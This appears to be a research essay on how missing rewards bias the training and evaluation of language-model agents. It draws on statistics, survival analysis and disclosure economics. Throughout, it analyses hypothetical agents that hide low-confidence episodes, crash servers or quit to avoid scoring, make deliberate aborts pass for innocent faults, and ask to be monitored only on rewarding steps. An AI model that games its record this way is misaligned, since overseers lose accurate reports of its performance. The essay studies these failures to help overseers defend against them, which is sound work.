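*The agent's estimate must predict the reward better than the record does.* In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict success before the model had written anything. On mathematics problems with the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe ranked a random success above a random failure 84% of the time, compared with 64% for a predictor based on the question's words, 61% for one based on its length,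 and 50% for guessing. On competition questions, probes also predicted another model's failures better than difficulty ratings derived from students' results did. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found that a signal from the model's internal activity predicted correct answers better than the model's stated confidence did, in three model families.

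The probe's advantage is sometimes small. On programming tasks, predictions from the words of the question were nearly as good as the probe's for one model, and slightly better for another. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's score on mathematics fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as the model's reasoning effort rose from low to high. But these probes read the model before it starts work. An agent 40 turns into a task may have a much better idea of how it is doing, although by then the transcript will show some of the same evidence.

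*Hiding must depend on that estimate.* The closest evidence comes from models that openly decline to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions. It got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it was allowed to abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence, measured beforehand from its answer probabilities, predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the difficulty of the question did. They then altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, to raise or lower its confidence. Abstention ranged from 66.5% at the lowest confidence setting to 7.0% at the highest, so confidence has a causal effect on abstention in that model.

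Abstaining when a prompt offers the option is very different from crashing a test server, and the selection was milder than in the invented example. If GPT-4o would have given the same answers without the option to abstain, it would have got about 59.5% of the skipped questions right. Scoring only the answered questions would then have overstated its accuracy by 5.4 points.

Training could make the selection stronger. When the learning algorithm masks unscored attempts, a hidden attempt has an advantage of zero. A scored attempt with success probability $c$ has an expected advantage proportional to $c-m$, where $m$ is the average among scored attempts. Updates would therefore favour hiding an attempt whenever $c<m$, provided that something in the agent's activity tracks $c$. With $m=0.75$, this includes any attempt with less than a 75% chance of passing. Scoring missing rewards as zero removes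 this incentive, because no attempt can score below zero.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of incentive deliberately, to discourage language models from making things up. A correct answer earned +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model was more likely right than wrong. Abstention rose in groups of attempts with only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups with at least one correct answer. When "I don't know" scored the same as a wrong answer, abstention almost disappeared. Training can therefore teach a model to withhold answers selectively, at least when withholding is a simple, visible option.

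*The record must lack the estimate.* Most logs do, and adding a confidence score might not be enough. Kumaran and colleagues found that answer probabilities and stated confidence each separately predicted abstention, and that the model's internal activity held more information than either. Weighting by one of these measures would probably reduce the bias but not remove it.

### If the log contains everything the agent knew

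One objection is that an AI agent has no private knowledge in the relevant sense, so its rewards are missing at random given the full log. Engineers can record everything a language model receives and the probability of each token it produces, whereas a patient's private worries never reach a hospital database. Any estimate of success the model has formed is a function of its weights and inputs.

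This is correct when hiding is a separate, random choice. Suppose the agent finishes its work, then samples an action to decide whether to submit the work for scoring, and the log records that action's probability. The reward can influence the sampling only through what the agent already knew, and all of that is in the log. We don't need to find $C$ inside the network, because the logged probability already reflects it.

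Suppose the low-confidence hider hides each of its 200 doubtful episodes with probability 0.9 instead of always. About 20 of them get a score, and about 4 of those pass. Each scored doubtful episode has a weight of 10, so the 4 passes count as 40 and the estimate returns to 64%. The estimate is noisier, with a standard error of about 2.4 points, compared with 1.5 if every episode had a score. If the agent hid doubtful episodes with probability 0.99, the standard error would be more than 6 points.

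The fix fails if the agent writes transcripts that never get a score, such as an answer that runs past the length limit or a program that reliably crashes the test server. The full transcript then determines $O$, so rewards are trivially missing at random, but $e(X)=0$ for the unscored transcripts and the formula divides by zero. An analyst could instead condition on less of the log, such as the prompt alone. Suppose the agent finishes within the limit on 80% of its attempts at one prompt and passes 75% of those. Weighting each finished attempt by 1/0.8 gives a pass rate of 75% for all attempts, which assumes that the unfinished attempts were just as good. But the tokens that made an answer too long also determined whether it was right, so the analyst has no separate random choice to use.

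Wang and colleagues note that if the state and action completely determine the reward and the next state, data that look missing not at random become missing at random. A complete transcript and a deterministic test program come close to meeting this condition. But an analyst can know that the transcript determines the reward without knowing what reward an unscored transcript would get.

The rescue can also fail because hiding changes the outcome. An agent that has switched off its monitor might stop early or take a shortcut. Each episode then has two possible rewards, one if it is scored and one if it is hidden. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) treats missing data this way, by analogy with the outcomes a patient would have under different treatments. The usual graphs in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* assume that whether a value goes missing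 does not affect the value.

If the agent that hides doubtful episodes with probability 0.9 also gives up whenever it hides, none of its 180 hidden episodes passes, and its actual pass rate is 60.4%. Weighting still gives 64%, the rate it would have achieved if every episode had been scored. That figure may interest an overseer who plans to make hiding impossible, but it overstates the agent's current pass rate.

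### Why the record cannot tell the agents apart

The hard-task hider and the low-confidence hider have identical records, so no test on those records can separate them. More generally, Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) prove in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any fitted model in which data are missing not at random, some model in which they are missing at random fits the recorded data exactly as well.

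The reason is easiest to see with a single reward. Any model's probability for an unscored episode splits into three factors:

$$P(X,O=0,R)=P(X)\;P(O=0\mid X)\;P(R\mid X,O=0).$$

The record contains $X$ and the fact that the reward is missing, so the analyst can test the first two factors. The last factor describes rewards that nobody saw, and it sums to one and disappears when the analyst sums over the possible values of $R$ to get the probability of the recorded data. The analyst can therefore replace it with the distribution among scored episodes, $P(R\mid X,O=1)$. The new model fits the record equally well, and under it rewards are missing at random. For the low-confidence hider, this replacement changes the number of hidden passes from 4 to $20\times 432/480=18$ on easy tasks and from 36 to 94.5 on hard tasks, which gives the hard-task hider.

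The paper also gives a more general recipe, which takes the replacement from the original model's overall distribution instead of from the scored cases. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) reports a 2014 result that this version yields a missing-at-random model only under an extra condition. In the example, the low-confidence hider passes 87.2% of all its easy tasks, so the recipe would give its hidden easy episodes that pass rate while the scored ones have 90%, and hiding would still depend on the reward. Basing the replacement on the scored episodes avoids this. The 2026 paper also shows that, when several variables can be missing in different patterns, methods designed for data missing at random remain valid under a condition weaker than missing at random. With one reward that is either present or absent, the two conditions are the same, so this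 result doesn't help an overseer with a single score.

Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a survey taken a month before Slovenia's independence vote, in which many people answered "don't know". Nine models' estimates of the share who would attend and vote yes ranged from 74.1% to 89.2%. The missing-at-random counterparts of the four models that fitted perfectly all gave 89.2%. The actual figure was 88.5%, so assuming missing at random worked well, and the paper recommends it as a sensible main analysis. However, only the vote could show that the assumption had worked, and the respondents had not been trained in a way that could reward them for leaving questions blank.

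The theorem still allows some tests. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* explains that an analyst can reject missing completely at random by checking whether recorded variables predict which rewards are missing. The random hider would lose about 100 rewards on each type of task, whereas the hard-task hider loses 20 on easy tasks and 180 on hard ones, a split that random hiding would almost never produce. If each episode has two scores, such as a test result and a human rating, and either can be missing, an analyst can also test a stricter version of missing at random. Under that version, among episodes with the same record and a known test result, the test result should not predict whether the human rating is missing. Failing this test refutes the stricter assumption, but passing it does not prove it.

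Some models with data missing not at random can also be tested. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) gives an example in which a model for two yes-or-no variables has seven parameters, while the recorded proportions can vary in eight independent ways, so some data sets will contradict the model. With a single reward and no further assumptions, the recorded data can't provide such a test. Evidence from outside the record can still distinguish between the two models in the theorem, because they differ in what they imply about the hidden outcomes.

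### If only the ranking matters

An overseer choosing between two policies does not need an exact pass rate for either. *A Framework of Decision-Relevant Observability* (Bleile, 2025) develops this idea as relative ignorability. Missing data are ignorable relative to an estimate if leaving them out does not change the estimate's expected value. In Bleile's illustration, two groups are both missing the top fifth of their values. Both averages are too low by about the same amount, and the difference between them stays at 4.03.

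Something similar can hold for pass rates. Suppose that a policy with true pass rate $p$ has each pass recorded with probability $a$ and each failure with probability $b$. The pass rate among scored episodes is

$$\frac{ap}{ap+b(1-p)},$$

which rises with $p$. If both policies have the same $a$ and $b$, the better policy also looks better. For example, if both lose half of their failures and none of their passes, true rates of 60% and 70% appear as 75% and 82%. The gap shrinks from ten points to about seven, but the order is right.

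The order can reverse when the policies hide differently. The low-confidence hider has a true rate of 64% but an observed rate of 75%, so it looks better than the old policy, whose observed rate of 70% is accurate. This argument assumes that both policies hide in the same way, which is least likely in the comparisons that matter most, because a policy that has learned to hide its failures is usually compared with one that hides less or not at all. The same problem arises within training, where the algorithm compares actions and some of them cause the reward to go missing.

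In Bleile's experiment, an agent crosses a small grid with part of the state, a single setting, hidden from it. The average return was 9.79 when the setting had no effect on movement and 7.06 when one value of the setting reversed every move. For missing rewards, her convergence theorem also requires that, given the observed state and action, the chance of recording a reward does not depend on its value. This is the missing-at-random assumption, so relative ignorability does not replace it for rewards.

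### Learning while rewards are missing

An algorithm that keeps choosing and observing might correct itself over time. Mahrooghi and colleagues study this possibility for bandits, the simplest problem in reinforcement learning. The learner repeatedly picks one of $n$ options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. Its regret after $T$ rounds is the total reward it loses by not always picking the best arm. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than $T$, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

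If each reward is recorded with probability $\gamma$, whatever the arm or the result, a standard algorithm has regret of order at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{nT\log T}{\gamma}}.$$

Losing a fifth of the rewards raises this bound by only about 12%. If rewards are missing at random given a recorded variable, such as task difficulty, an algorithm that estimates the average reward within each level of that variable achieves a similar rate.

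Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that ignores the recorded variable, there is a problem on which its regret grows in proportion to $T$. For example, the arms might be the hard-task hider and a rival that passes 73% of its episodes and always gets a score. An algorithm that ignores difficulty would settle on the hider, which appears to pass 75%, and lose 1.75 points per episode for as long as it ran. In the paper's ten-arm simulation, the standard algorithm's regret grew almost linearly, while the algorithm that used the recorded variable did far better.

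They note that when rewards are missing not at random, the average reward of an arm is not identified without further structure, so picking the arm more often doesn't help. They also have an algorithm for this case. It requires a shadow variable, along with technical conditions that let the learner work out the missing rewards from it. Under these conditions, regret again grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$.

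All of these results assume that each arm draws its reward and its observation indicator from a fixed distribution. A finished policy meets this assumption, so the methods could help an overseer choose among several finished policies. But each training update in effect creates a new arm with its own chance of hiding its reward, and the learner replaces the old arm before collecting much data about it. Regret also counts the true reward of every round, recorded or not, so hiding failures does not improve an arm's standing, whereas a training algorithm that masks unscored episodes counts only the recorded ones.

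## Episodes that stop early and the question of who stopped them

When an episode stops early, its reward may be missing, but the log usually records the turn at which it stopped. Survival analysis, the statistics of the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure, has standard methods for such records. Most of them assume that whatever stopped the observation is unrelated to what would have happened next. This assumption is safe when a time limit ends the episode, but often unsafe when the agent ends it.

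### Independent and informative censoring

Let $T$ be the turn at which an episode would finish its task if nothing interrupted it, and let $C$ be the turn at which something would cut it off. The log contains the smaller of the two and shows which one it was. Censoring is independent if, among episodes with the same record $X$,

$$P(T>t,\;C>c\mid X)=P(T>t\mid X)\;P(C>c\mid X).$$

If the equation fails, the censoring is informative, meaning that the time an episode was cut off carries information about when it would have finished.

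Informative censoring is the counterpart of rewards missing not at random. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with patients who drop out of a trial. The censoring is informative if a patient leaves because of how they feel that day and nobody recorded it, but not if they leave because of a side effect already on the chart, since the recorded data then explain the dropout.

A fixed time limit is the simplest case. If every episode stops at turn 50, $C$ is constant and therefore independent of everything. We can then use the log to estimate without bias how many episodes finish by each turn up to 50, but it contains no information about later turns. The rewards of truncated episodes can still be missing not at random, because tasks that need more than 50 turns may also be the ones the agent gets wrong.

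A standard survival estimate can be wrong when the agent ends its own episodes. Suppose 50 of 100 episodes would finish between turns 11 and 20, and the other 50 are stuck and would never finish. Under the fixed limit, the log correctly shows that half finish. If the agent instead recognises the stuck episodes and quits them at turn 10, the estimate assumes they would have gone on like the 50 still running. Those all finish by turn 20, so the estimate is that all 100 would have finished by then.

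Independent censoring can also mislead an analyst who drops the interrupted episodes. Suppose a server fails with probability 1% at every turn, whatever the agent does. An episode of 10 turns finishes without interruption with probability 90%, and one of 50 turns with probability 61%. If half of the attempts at a task pass in 10 turns and half fail after 50, the pass rate among the uninterrupted attempts is 60%. Weighting each of these attempts by the inverse of its probability of finishing uninterrupted restores the true 50%, but only because the failure rate is known and doesn't depend on the agent.

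### Why the log cannot show that censoring is independent

*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) considers an animal exposed to several possible causes of death. Each cause has a potential survival time, the age at which the animal would die if that were the only risk. The experimenter sees only the smallest of these times and the corresponding cause. An episode that can finish or be cut off has the same structure, with $T$ and $C$ as the two potential times.

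Unlimited data would fix two functions: $Q_1(t)$, the probability that an episode runs past $t$ and then finishes, and $Q_2(t)$, the probability that it runs past $t$ and then gets cut off. The analyst wants $H_1(t)=P(T>t)$, the share of episodes that would still be unfinished at $t$ if nothing ever cut them off. Tsiatis proved that for any $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ there is a pair of independent times that reproduces them exactly. The finishing time in that pair has

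$$H_1^*(t)=\exp\left(\int_0^t\frac{Q_1'(x)}{Q_1(x)+Q_2(x)}\,dx\right).$$

The negative of the fraction is the rate at which episodes finish at time $x$, among those still running. The formula applies that rate to the interrupted episodes too.

His example shows how wrong this can be. Let the two times have the joint distribution

$$P(T>t,\;C>c)=\exp(-0.1t-0.2c-0.02\,tc).$$

The last term makes the times dependent. Episodes that would take longest to finish tend to be cut off soonest, much as happens when an agent quits because it is stuck. Without interruptions, $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of episodes would still be unfinished at time 10. An analyst who assumes independence calculates $e^{-2}$, or 14%, and so believes that 86% would have finished, when the true figure is 63%. The dependent and independent models fit the log equally well. Tsiatis adds that researchers were often pleased when a model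 with independent risks fitted their data, although the fit was no evidence of independence.

The theorem is a forerunner, for stopping times, of the 2008 result of Molenberghs and colleagues that every model with data missing not at random has a missing-at-random counterpart. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which the theorem no longer applies to two families of models once variables such as task difficulty are recorded. In one family, the variable multiplies the rate of finishing by a fixed factor, and in the other it stretches the time scale. An analyst who uses these models replaces the assumption of independence with one about the form of the agent's behaviour, which training can change from one week to the next.

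### Outcomes that are missing and outcomes that never existed

Suppose an agent submits a finished program and the test server then loses power. The reward still has a definite value, and anyone who kept the files can run the tests later. If the agent instead deletes its work and quits at turn 12, there is nothing to test, and the reward it "would have earned" depends on what we assume it would have done if it hadn't quit.

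Medical statisticians deal with the same difference. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes guidelines on drug testing for regulators in several regions. Its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) separates missing data from intercurrent events, which are events after the start of treatment that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. A patient has missing data if the trial closes before anything has happened to them, whereas switching drugs is an intercurrent event. A measurement due after a patient's death does not exist, and ICH advises against treating it as missing.

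Researchers therefore have to define the quantity they want, which ICH calls the estimand, before they choose how to estimate it. The definition must cover every kind of intercurrent event, and the addendum describes five strategies for handling these events. Each corresponds to a way of scoring aborted episodes.

| Strategy | What a trial measures | Rule for an aborted episode |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The outcome, whether or not the event occurred | Test whatever the agent left behind |
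| Hypothetical | The outcome if the event had not occurred | Resume or repeat the episode without the interruption, or estimate its result |
| Composite | An outcome that includes the event itself | Score the abort as a failure, or penalise it |
| While on treatment | The outcome up to the event | Score the progress made before the stop |
| Principal stratum | The effect among patients who would not have the event | Compare policies only on tasks that neither would abort |

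The hypothetical strategy suits server faults because "the same agent on a working server" has a clear meaning. It suits quitting much less well, because "if the agent had not quit" could mean that engineers had disabled the quit command or that the agent had seen a reason to continue, and the results could differ. ICH sees little regulatory interest in what would have happened if patients who stopped because of side effects had continued, and notes that being unable to tolerate a drug may itself be evidence against a good outcome.

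Wang and colleagues use the hypothetical strategy for all missing data, asking what a policy would earn if no sequence were cut short. They criticise the common practice of entering a large negative reward, such as −10 or −100, when a sequence is cut short, because the size of the penalty can greatly change the policy's estimated value. This criticism is sound for their question, but an overseer who will deploy an agent that quits also needs to know how it performs with quitting included, which a composite score can measure.

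Masking resembles the principal-stratum strategy but differs in keeping the episodes that actually finished. ICH warns against comparing treatments on subsets of this kind, because the patients who have the event on one drug are often not those who have it on the other, so the comparison mixes the effect of the drugs with differences between the patients. Similarly, a policy that aborts its hardest tasks would be scored on easier tasks than the policy it is compared with. Unlike a trial statistician, an overseer can run both policies on the same task many times and keep the tasks that both nearly always finish.

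An analysis can use different strategies for different events. Suppose that server faults caused 120 of the 200 blanks in the example record and that the agent caused the other 80 by quitting. Dropping all the blanks gives the new policy its 75%. Scoring the quits as failures and dropping only the faults gives 600/880, or 68%, and scoring every blank as a failure gives 60%. The new policy beats the old policy's 70% only under the first rule, so the comparison depends on whether quitting counts as failing. ICH wants researchers to settle such questions before the trial. Doing so here would stop an overseer from choosing the rule that gives the preferred answer.

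The addendum also recommends a plan for recording why data are missing. A patient recorded as "loss to follow-up" may have stopped treatment because it was not working. "Timeout" in an agent's log can be equally uninformative.

### CANOPY's fault quarantine

Treating faults and quits differently requires telling them apart. CANOPY, the training method of Pu and colleagues, relies on the rule described earlier. It scores crashes the agent caused as failures, and it drops, or quarantines, episodes hit by a server fault.

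The agent's failures include endless loops, excessive memory use, a pathological series of requests that causes a timeout, and corruption confined to its own episode. The server's faults include a process that crashes or stops responding, a request that fails at the infrastructure level, and corruption that spreads from one episode to another.

The algorithm removes quarantined episodes from their group before it computes the group's average and spread. If it scored them as zero first and skipped them only in the update, these false failures would still lower the baseline for every other attempt. But quarantine cannot recover a lost success. When one attempt in a group of 32 passes, it has an advantage of $\sqrt{31}$, or about 5.6, and each failure has about −0.18. If a server fault hits that one attempt, only failures remain, and the agent learns nothing from the task in that round, whether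 the algorithm quarantines the episode or scores it as zero.

Software uses a heuristic to attribute a crash to the agent or the server, and the two possible errors shift the pass rate in opposite directions. Suppose 100 episodes include 60 passes, 30 failures and 10 crashes. If the agent caused all the crashes, its pass rate is 60%, but software that attributes them to the server drops those episodes and reports 67%. If the server caused all the crashes, and those episodes would have passed as often as the rest, the correct rate is 67%, but software that attributes them to the agent reports 60%.

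The errors may not cancel out during training. An agent-caused crash that is mistaken for a server fault doesn't receive the negative advantage that an ordinary failure does. If some kinds of crash are reliably mistaken for server faults, their share may grow, as the share of truncated answers can under masking. Blaming the agent for server faults mainly adds noise, although it also penalises long episodes, which run into more faults. Pu and colleagues know of no exact way to tell who caused a fault when the agent runs arbitrary code among the environment's own processes. They report no sign that their agent exploited this ambiguity.

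Some teams do not try to determine who stopped an episode. *PyVision-RL* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains models to analyse images and videos by writing Python code. It excludes every broken attempt from training, including those in which the agent's own code timed out, failed to run or produced too many images. This prevents broken attempts from crashing the training run. But it also gives an attempt with broken code an advantage of zero, while an attempt with working code and a wrong answer usually gets a negative one.

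Since nobody counted the quarantined episodes, their effect on CANOPY's results is unknown. According to the logs, no episodes were lost while the model was generating text, but this does not rule out losses from faults in the environment. Pu and colleagues propose retraining with every quarantined episode scored as a failure, which they say would put an upper bound on the selection effect. This works for a fixed policy, because no missing reward can be lower than the reward for a failure. The bound is less certain with retraining, because the false failures would also change what the agent learns, and the retrained agent would cause crashes of its own. Counting the quarantined episodes for each task would be much easier and would at least show how many rewards are missing.

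The available evidence on the size of the effect is indirect. Training runs levelled off at about 47% of AppWorld tasks completed before Pu and colleagues stabilised the server, and comparable runs reached 73–74% afterwards. That gain of more than 26 points is larger than the effect of any of the six changes to the training method they tested, the largest of which was a 17.4-point drop.

Besides quarantine, the stabilisation added memory caps, automatic replacement of unhealthy processes and stricter separation between episodes. The old server had been silently corrupting environments, so some correct work may have received a false zero ($O=1$ with a wrong value). Other episodes were lost altogether ($O=0$). The new server reduced both problems at once, and Pu and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the gain came from each.

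### A lower score for producing nothing

In a second set of runs, the same team trained an agent to repair software under a different rule. A patch that failed its tests scored 0, while a crash, a timeout, a missing patch or a patch that could not be applied scored −0.2. This is a composite strategy that ranks an abort below a failure. It was meant to distinguish producing nothing to test from producing a wrong patch.

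Group-relative scoring can enlarge the effect of this small penalty. Suppose that 12 of 16 attempts produce wrong patches and 4 crash. If all 16 scored zero, the agent would learn nothing from the group. With the penalty, each wrong patch has an advantage of +0.58 and each crash −1.73. A penalty of −2 would give the same advantages, because the algorithm divides by the spread of rewards in the group. If one of the 12 patches were correct, it would have an advantage of +3.67, each wrong patch −0.05 and each crash −0.79. As with truncation penalties, the agent can gain on problems it never solves by submitting wrong patches instead of crashing. The share of test problems solved rose from 31.3% to 47.9% in these runs, but there was no comparison run without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

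For the final evaluation, Pu and colleagues could not obtain the software needed to run 5 of the 500 test problems, and they scored those as failures. The agent did not cause these gaps. Counting them as failures can lower the result by at most one percentage point, and it means readers don't have to trust an exclusion rule.

### What silence is worth

Often nobody can establish who stopped an episode, but the overseer still has to assign a score to the missing data. Economists have studied this problem for sellers and company managers who can withhold information but cannot lie about it. An agent watched by a truthful monitor is in the same position.

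*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the box held three, the seller could have said "at least three" and charged more. A seller who says nothing must therefore have an empty box. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) credits the result to Grossman and to Paul Milgrom, who also published it in 1981.

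Suppose the quality of an agent's work, such as the share of tests it passes, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the overseer gives hidden results the average score of 0.5, the agent gains by showing every result above 0.5. The results still hidden then average 0.25, so the overseer lowers their score to 0.25, and the agent shows everything above that. This process, known as unravelling, continues until only the worst possible result stays hidden.

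Masking reverses this process because it in effect scores a missing result at the recorded average. If that average starts at 0.5, the agent gains by hiding everything below 0.5. This raises the recorded average to 0.75, so the agent now gains by hiding everything below 0.75, and so on until it shows only results close to 1. This assumes the agent knows its results and can hide them without penalty, and training noise would probably stop the cycle earlier.

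Unravelling stops before full disclosure if some people stay silent for innocent reasons. Dye (1985) argued in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that managers can sometimes withhold bad news that would affect their share price, such as a poor earnings forecast, because other managers have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it. Investors cannot tell the two groups apart. Similarly, if some episodes crash by accident, an agent can end a bad episode deliberately and have it pass for one of those crashes.

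Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, derives the point at which hiding stops. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability of an innocent crash, $\mu$ the average quality, $f$ its density and $F(k)$ the probability of a quality below $k$. The overseer scores silence at the average quality of all silent episodes. The agent hides results below that score and shows the rest, so the cut-off $k$ has to equal the score:

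$$k=\frac{\epsilon\mu+(1-\epsilon)\int_0^k x f(x)\,dx}{\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)F(k)}.$$

The numerator adds the innocent episodes, with average quality $\mu$, to the hidden ones, and the denominator is the total share of silent episodes. With quality uniform on 0 to 1, this becomes $(1-\epsilon)k^2+2\epsilon k-\epsilon=0$, which gives

$$k=\frac{\sqrt\epsilon}{1+\sqrt\epsilon}.$$

If 10% of episodes crash without the agent causing it, $k$ is about 0.24, and the agent withholds every result below $k$. The total share of silent episodes is exactly $\sqrt\epsilon$.

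| Innocent crashes | Results withheld | Silent episodes in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 0.24 | 31.6% |
| 1% | below 0.09 | 10% |
| 0.1% | below 0.03 | 3.2% |

So even if only 1% of episodes crash innocently, nine in ten silent episodes hide a bad result. Because the rate of silence scales with the square root of the innocent crash rate, engineers have to make innocent crashes a hundred times rarer to make silence ten times rarer. A good fault quarantine also helps, since each innocent crash it correctly identifies can no longer hide a bad result.

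### Committing to score silence as zero

An overseer could instead announce in advance that every episode with a missing result will score zero. Hiding a result then never raises the agent's score, so the agent shows all its results, and the only ones still missing are the 10% that go missing without the agent causing it. Those episodes would have averaged 0.5 but now score zero, which lowers the policy's average score from 0.5 to 0.45.

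Judged by accuracy alone, this is a poor choice. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) proves that for a broad class of such problems, no rule announced in advance is more accurate than scoring silence, after the fact, at the average value of those who stay silent. In one example, a dean wants to pay professors what they are worth. Half of them have no evidence and are worth 60 on average, a quarter can prove that they are worth 90, and a quarter have evidence that they are worth only 30. Those with bad evidence stay silent, and the dean pays every silent professor 50, the average for the silent group. To get the bad evidence, the dean would have to pay at least as much for it as for silence. Paying 30 for both would achieve this, but it would underpay the professors with no evidence by 30 on average and raise the average squared error from 150 to 450.

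The same comparison in the uniform case gives a mean squared error of about 0.019 when the overseer scores silence at 0.24 and 0.033 when it scores silence at zero. The best score to announce in advance is again 0.24, as the theorem implies.

The theorem takes the quality of the work as given, and training changes that quality. Ben-Porath and colleagues let the agent choose its project before it decides what to show. One project always yields 4, while the other yields 0 or 6 with equal probability and so averages only 3. The observer doesn't see which project the agent picks. If the observer expects the safe project, silence is worth 4. An agent that secretly switches to the risky one can hide a 0 and show a 6. If it has evidence to show with probability $q$, its expected payoff is

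$$(1-q)\,4+q\left(\tfrac12\cdot4+\tfrac12\cdot6\right)=4+q,$$

which is more than the safe project's 4. When $q$ is at most one half, the only equilibrium is the risky project. The observer then expects it, and the agent ends up with an average of 3. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that, across all such problems, the loss can approach half of the best achievable payoff but never exceed it.

Scoring missing rewards as zero removes this distortion. The safe project then earns $4q$ on average and the risky one $3q$, so the agent picks the better project. For a learning algorithm, this advantage may well outweigh the loss of accuracy on crashes the agent didn't cause.

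The overseer's estimate of a policy's quality can also differ from the training score. If scoring missing results as zero has stopped all hiding, the results still missing were lost to crashes the agent didn't cause, and the average of the recorded results is a fair estimate. In the uniform example, that average is 0.5, while the average training score is 0.45. The estimate is fair only if neither it nor anything else rewards hiding, and if these crashes are equally likely for good and bad work.

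### How much the agent has to know

These disclosure models assume that an agent with something to hide knows its result. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and a manager in Dye's model who has information knows exactly what it is. A language model may never have access to its reward and can act only on an estimate. If that estimate carries no information about the reward, hiding is random and the only harm is the lost data.

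Suppose the agent knows its results only partly, so that its estimates are right on average but range only from 0.25 to 0.75. Shifting or stretching a distribution doesn't change the probability of disclosure, according to Smith's lecture, so with 10% innocent crashes this agent is silent in 31.6% of episodes, just like one that knows its results exactly. But it withholds work with an estimated quality below 0.37, and some of that work is good. Its recorded results average 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the fully informed agent and a true average of 0.5. The share of silent episodes is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent knows about its own failures or how biased its record is.

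## Outcomes that no amount of data will reveal

More episodes usually narrow an estimate, but they can narrow it around the wrong value if the agent stops early enough or crashes strategically. In the worst cases, some kinds of outcome are never recorded. The positivity condition rules this out, but an agent that influences its own record can violate it in two ways.

### Two kinds of positivity

Positivity over cases requires that every situation $s$ and action $a$ that occurs has some chance of a score:

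$$P(O=1\mid S=s,A=a)>0.$$

Positivity over values requires this for every reward $r$ that can occur there:

$$P(O=1\mid S=s,A=a,R=r)>0.$$

Positivity over values implies positivity over cases, but not the reverse. Suppose an agent attempts one kind of task 100 times, passes 60 times and hides every failure, leaving 40 blanks in the record. Positivity over cases holds because each attempt has a 60% chance of a recorded score, but positivity over values fails because a failure has no chance of being recorded. Inverse-probability weighting counts each of the 60 passes 1/0.6 times, for a total of 100, and gives an estimated pass rate of 100%.

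If an agent passes 60 of 100 attempts and hides every failure, the record shows 60 passes and 40 blanks. An agent that passes every attempt but loses 40% of its scores to random faults would leave the same record, and no number of further attempts would distinguish the two. If the first agent hid only nine in ten of its failures, the record would contain 60 passes and 4 failures. An analyst who knew the recording probabilities could then count each failure ten times and recover the 60% pass rate. When every failure is hidden, there are no recorded failures to weight. An overseer who knew that the system records every pass could still infer that all the blanks are failures, but they would have to learn that from outside the record.

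### A separate process for the monitor

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent sees a state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) adds a second process of the same kind for the monitor. The paper's example is a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home.

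1. The agent sees the environment state $s^e$ (it is in the kitchen with a jug of water) and the monitor state $s^m$ (the owner is at home).
2. It chooses a joint action, made up of an environment action $a^e$ (pour) and a monitor action $a^m$ (ask the owner to watch).
3. The environment generates a reward $r^e$, which depends only on $s^e$ and $a^e$. The monitor generates a reward $r^m$ of its own, often a cost for being watched.
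4. The monitor function takes $r^e$, $s^m$ and $a^m$ and returns either a number or the symbol $\bot$, which means that the agent sees no reward.
5. Both states change. The next monitor state can depend on what the agent did in the environment, so the robot can lose its audience by walking into another room.

The agent's goal is to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,(r^e_t+r^m_t),$$

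where $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The sum contains the true reward $r^e$, seen or unseen, so water spilled while the owner is out costs as much as water spilled in front of them. Under masking, by contrast, a hidden failure costs nothing. The guarantees also assume a truthful monitor, so $O=1$ when it returns $r^e$ and $O=0$ when it returns $\bot$.

### Reading an unseen reward as zero, or ignoring it

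An agent that treats $\bot$ as zero can mistake a losing route for a profitable one. Parisi and colleagues give an example with three places, A, B and C. A round trip between A and B gives rewards of +2 one way and −10 the other, while a round trip between B and C gives +1 and −1. Being watched carries no penalty. The agent asks to be watched only on the +2 leg, concludes that the A–B round trip earns 2, and loses 8 every time it makes the trip.

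The same thing happened in their experiments on a three-by-three grid, with a goal worth 1, penalty cells worth −10 and 0.2 deducted for each monitored step. The agent that read $\bot$ as zero crossed the penalty cells unmonitored and asked for monitoring only when it was about to reach the goal. Scoring missing results as zero removed the incentive to hide in the earlier pass/fail case because no score there was below zero. Here the agent gains by hiding, because a hidden −10 is read as zero.

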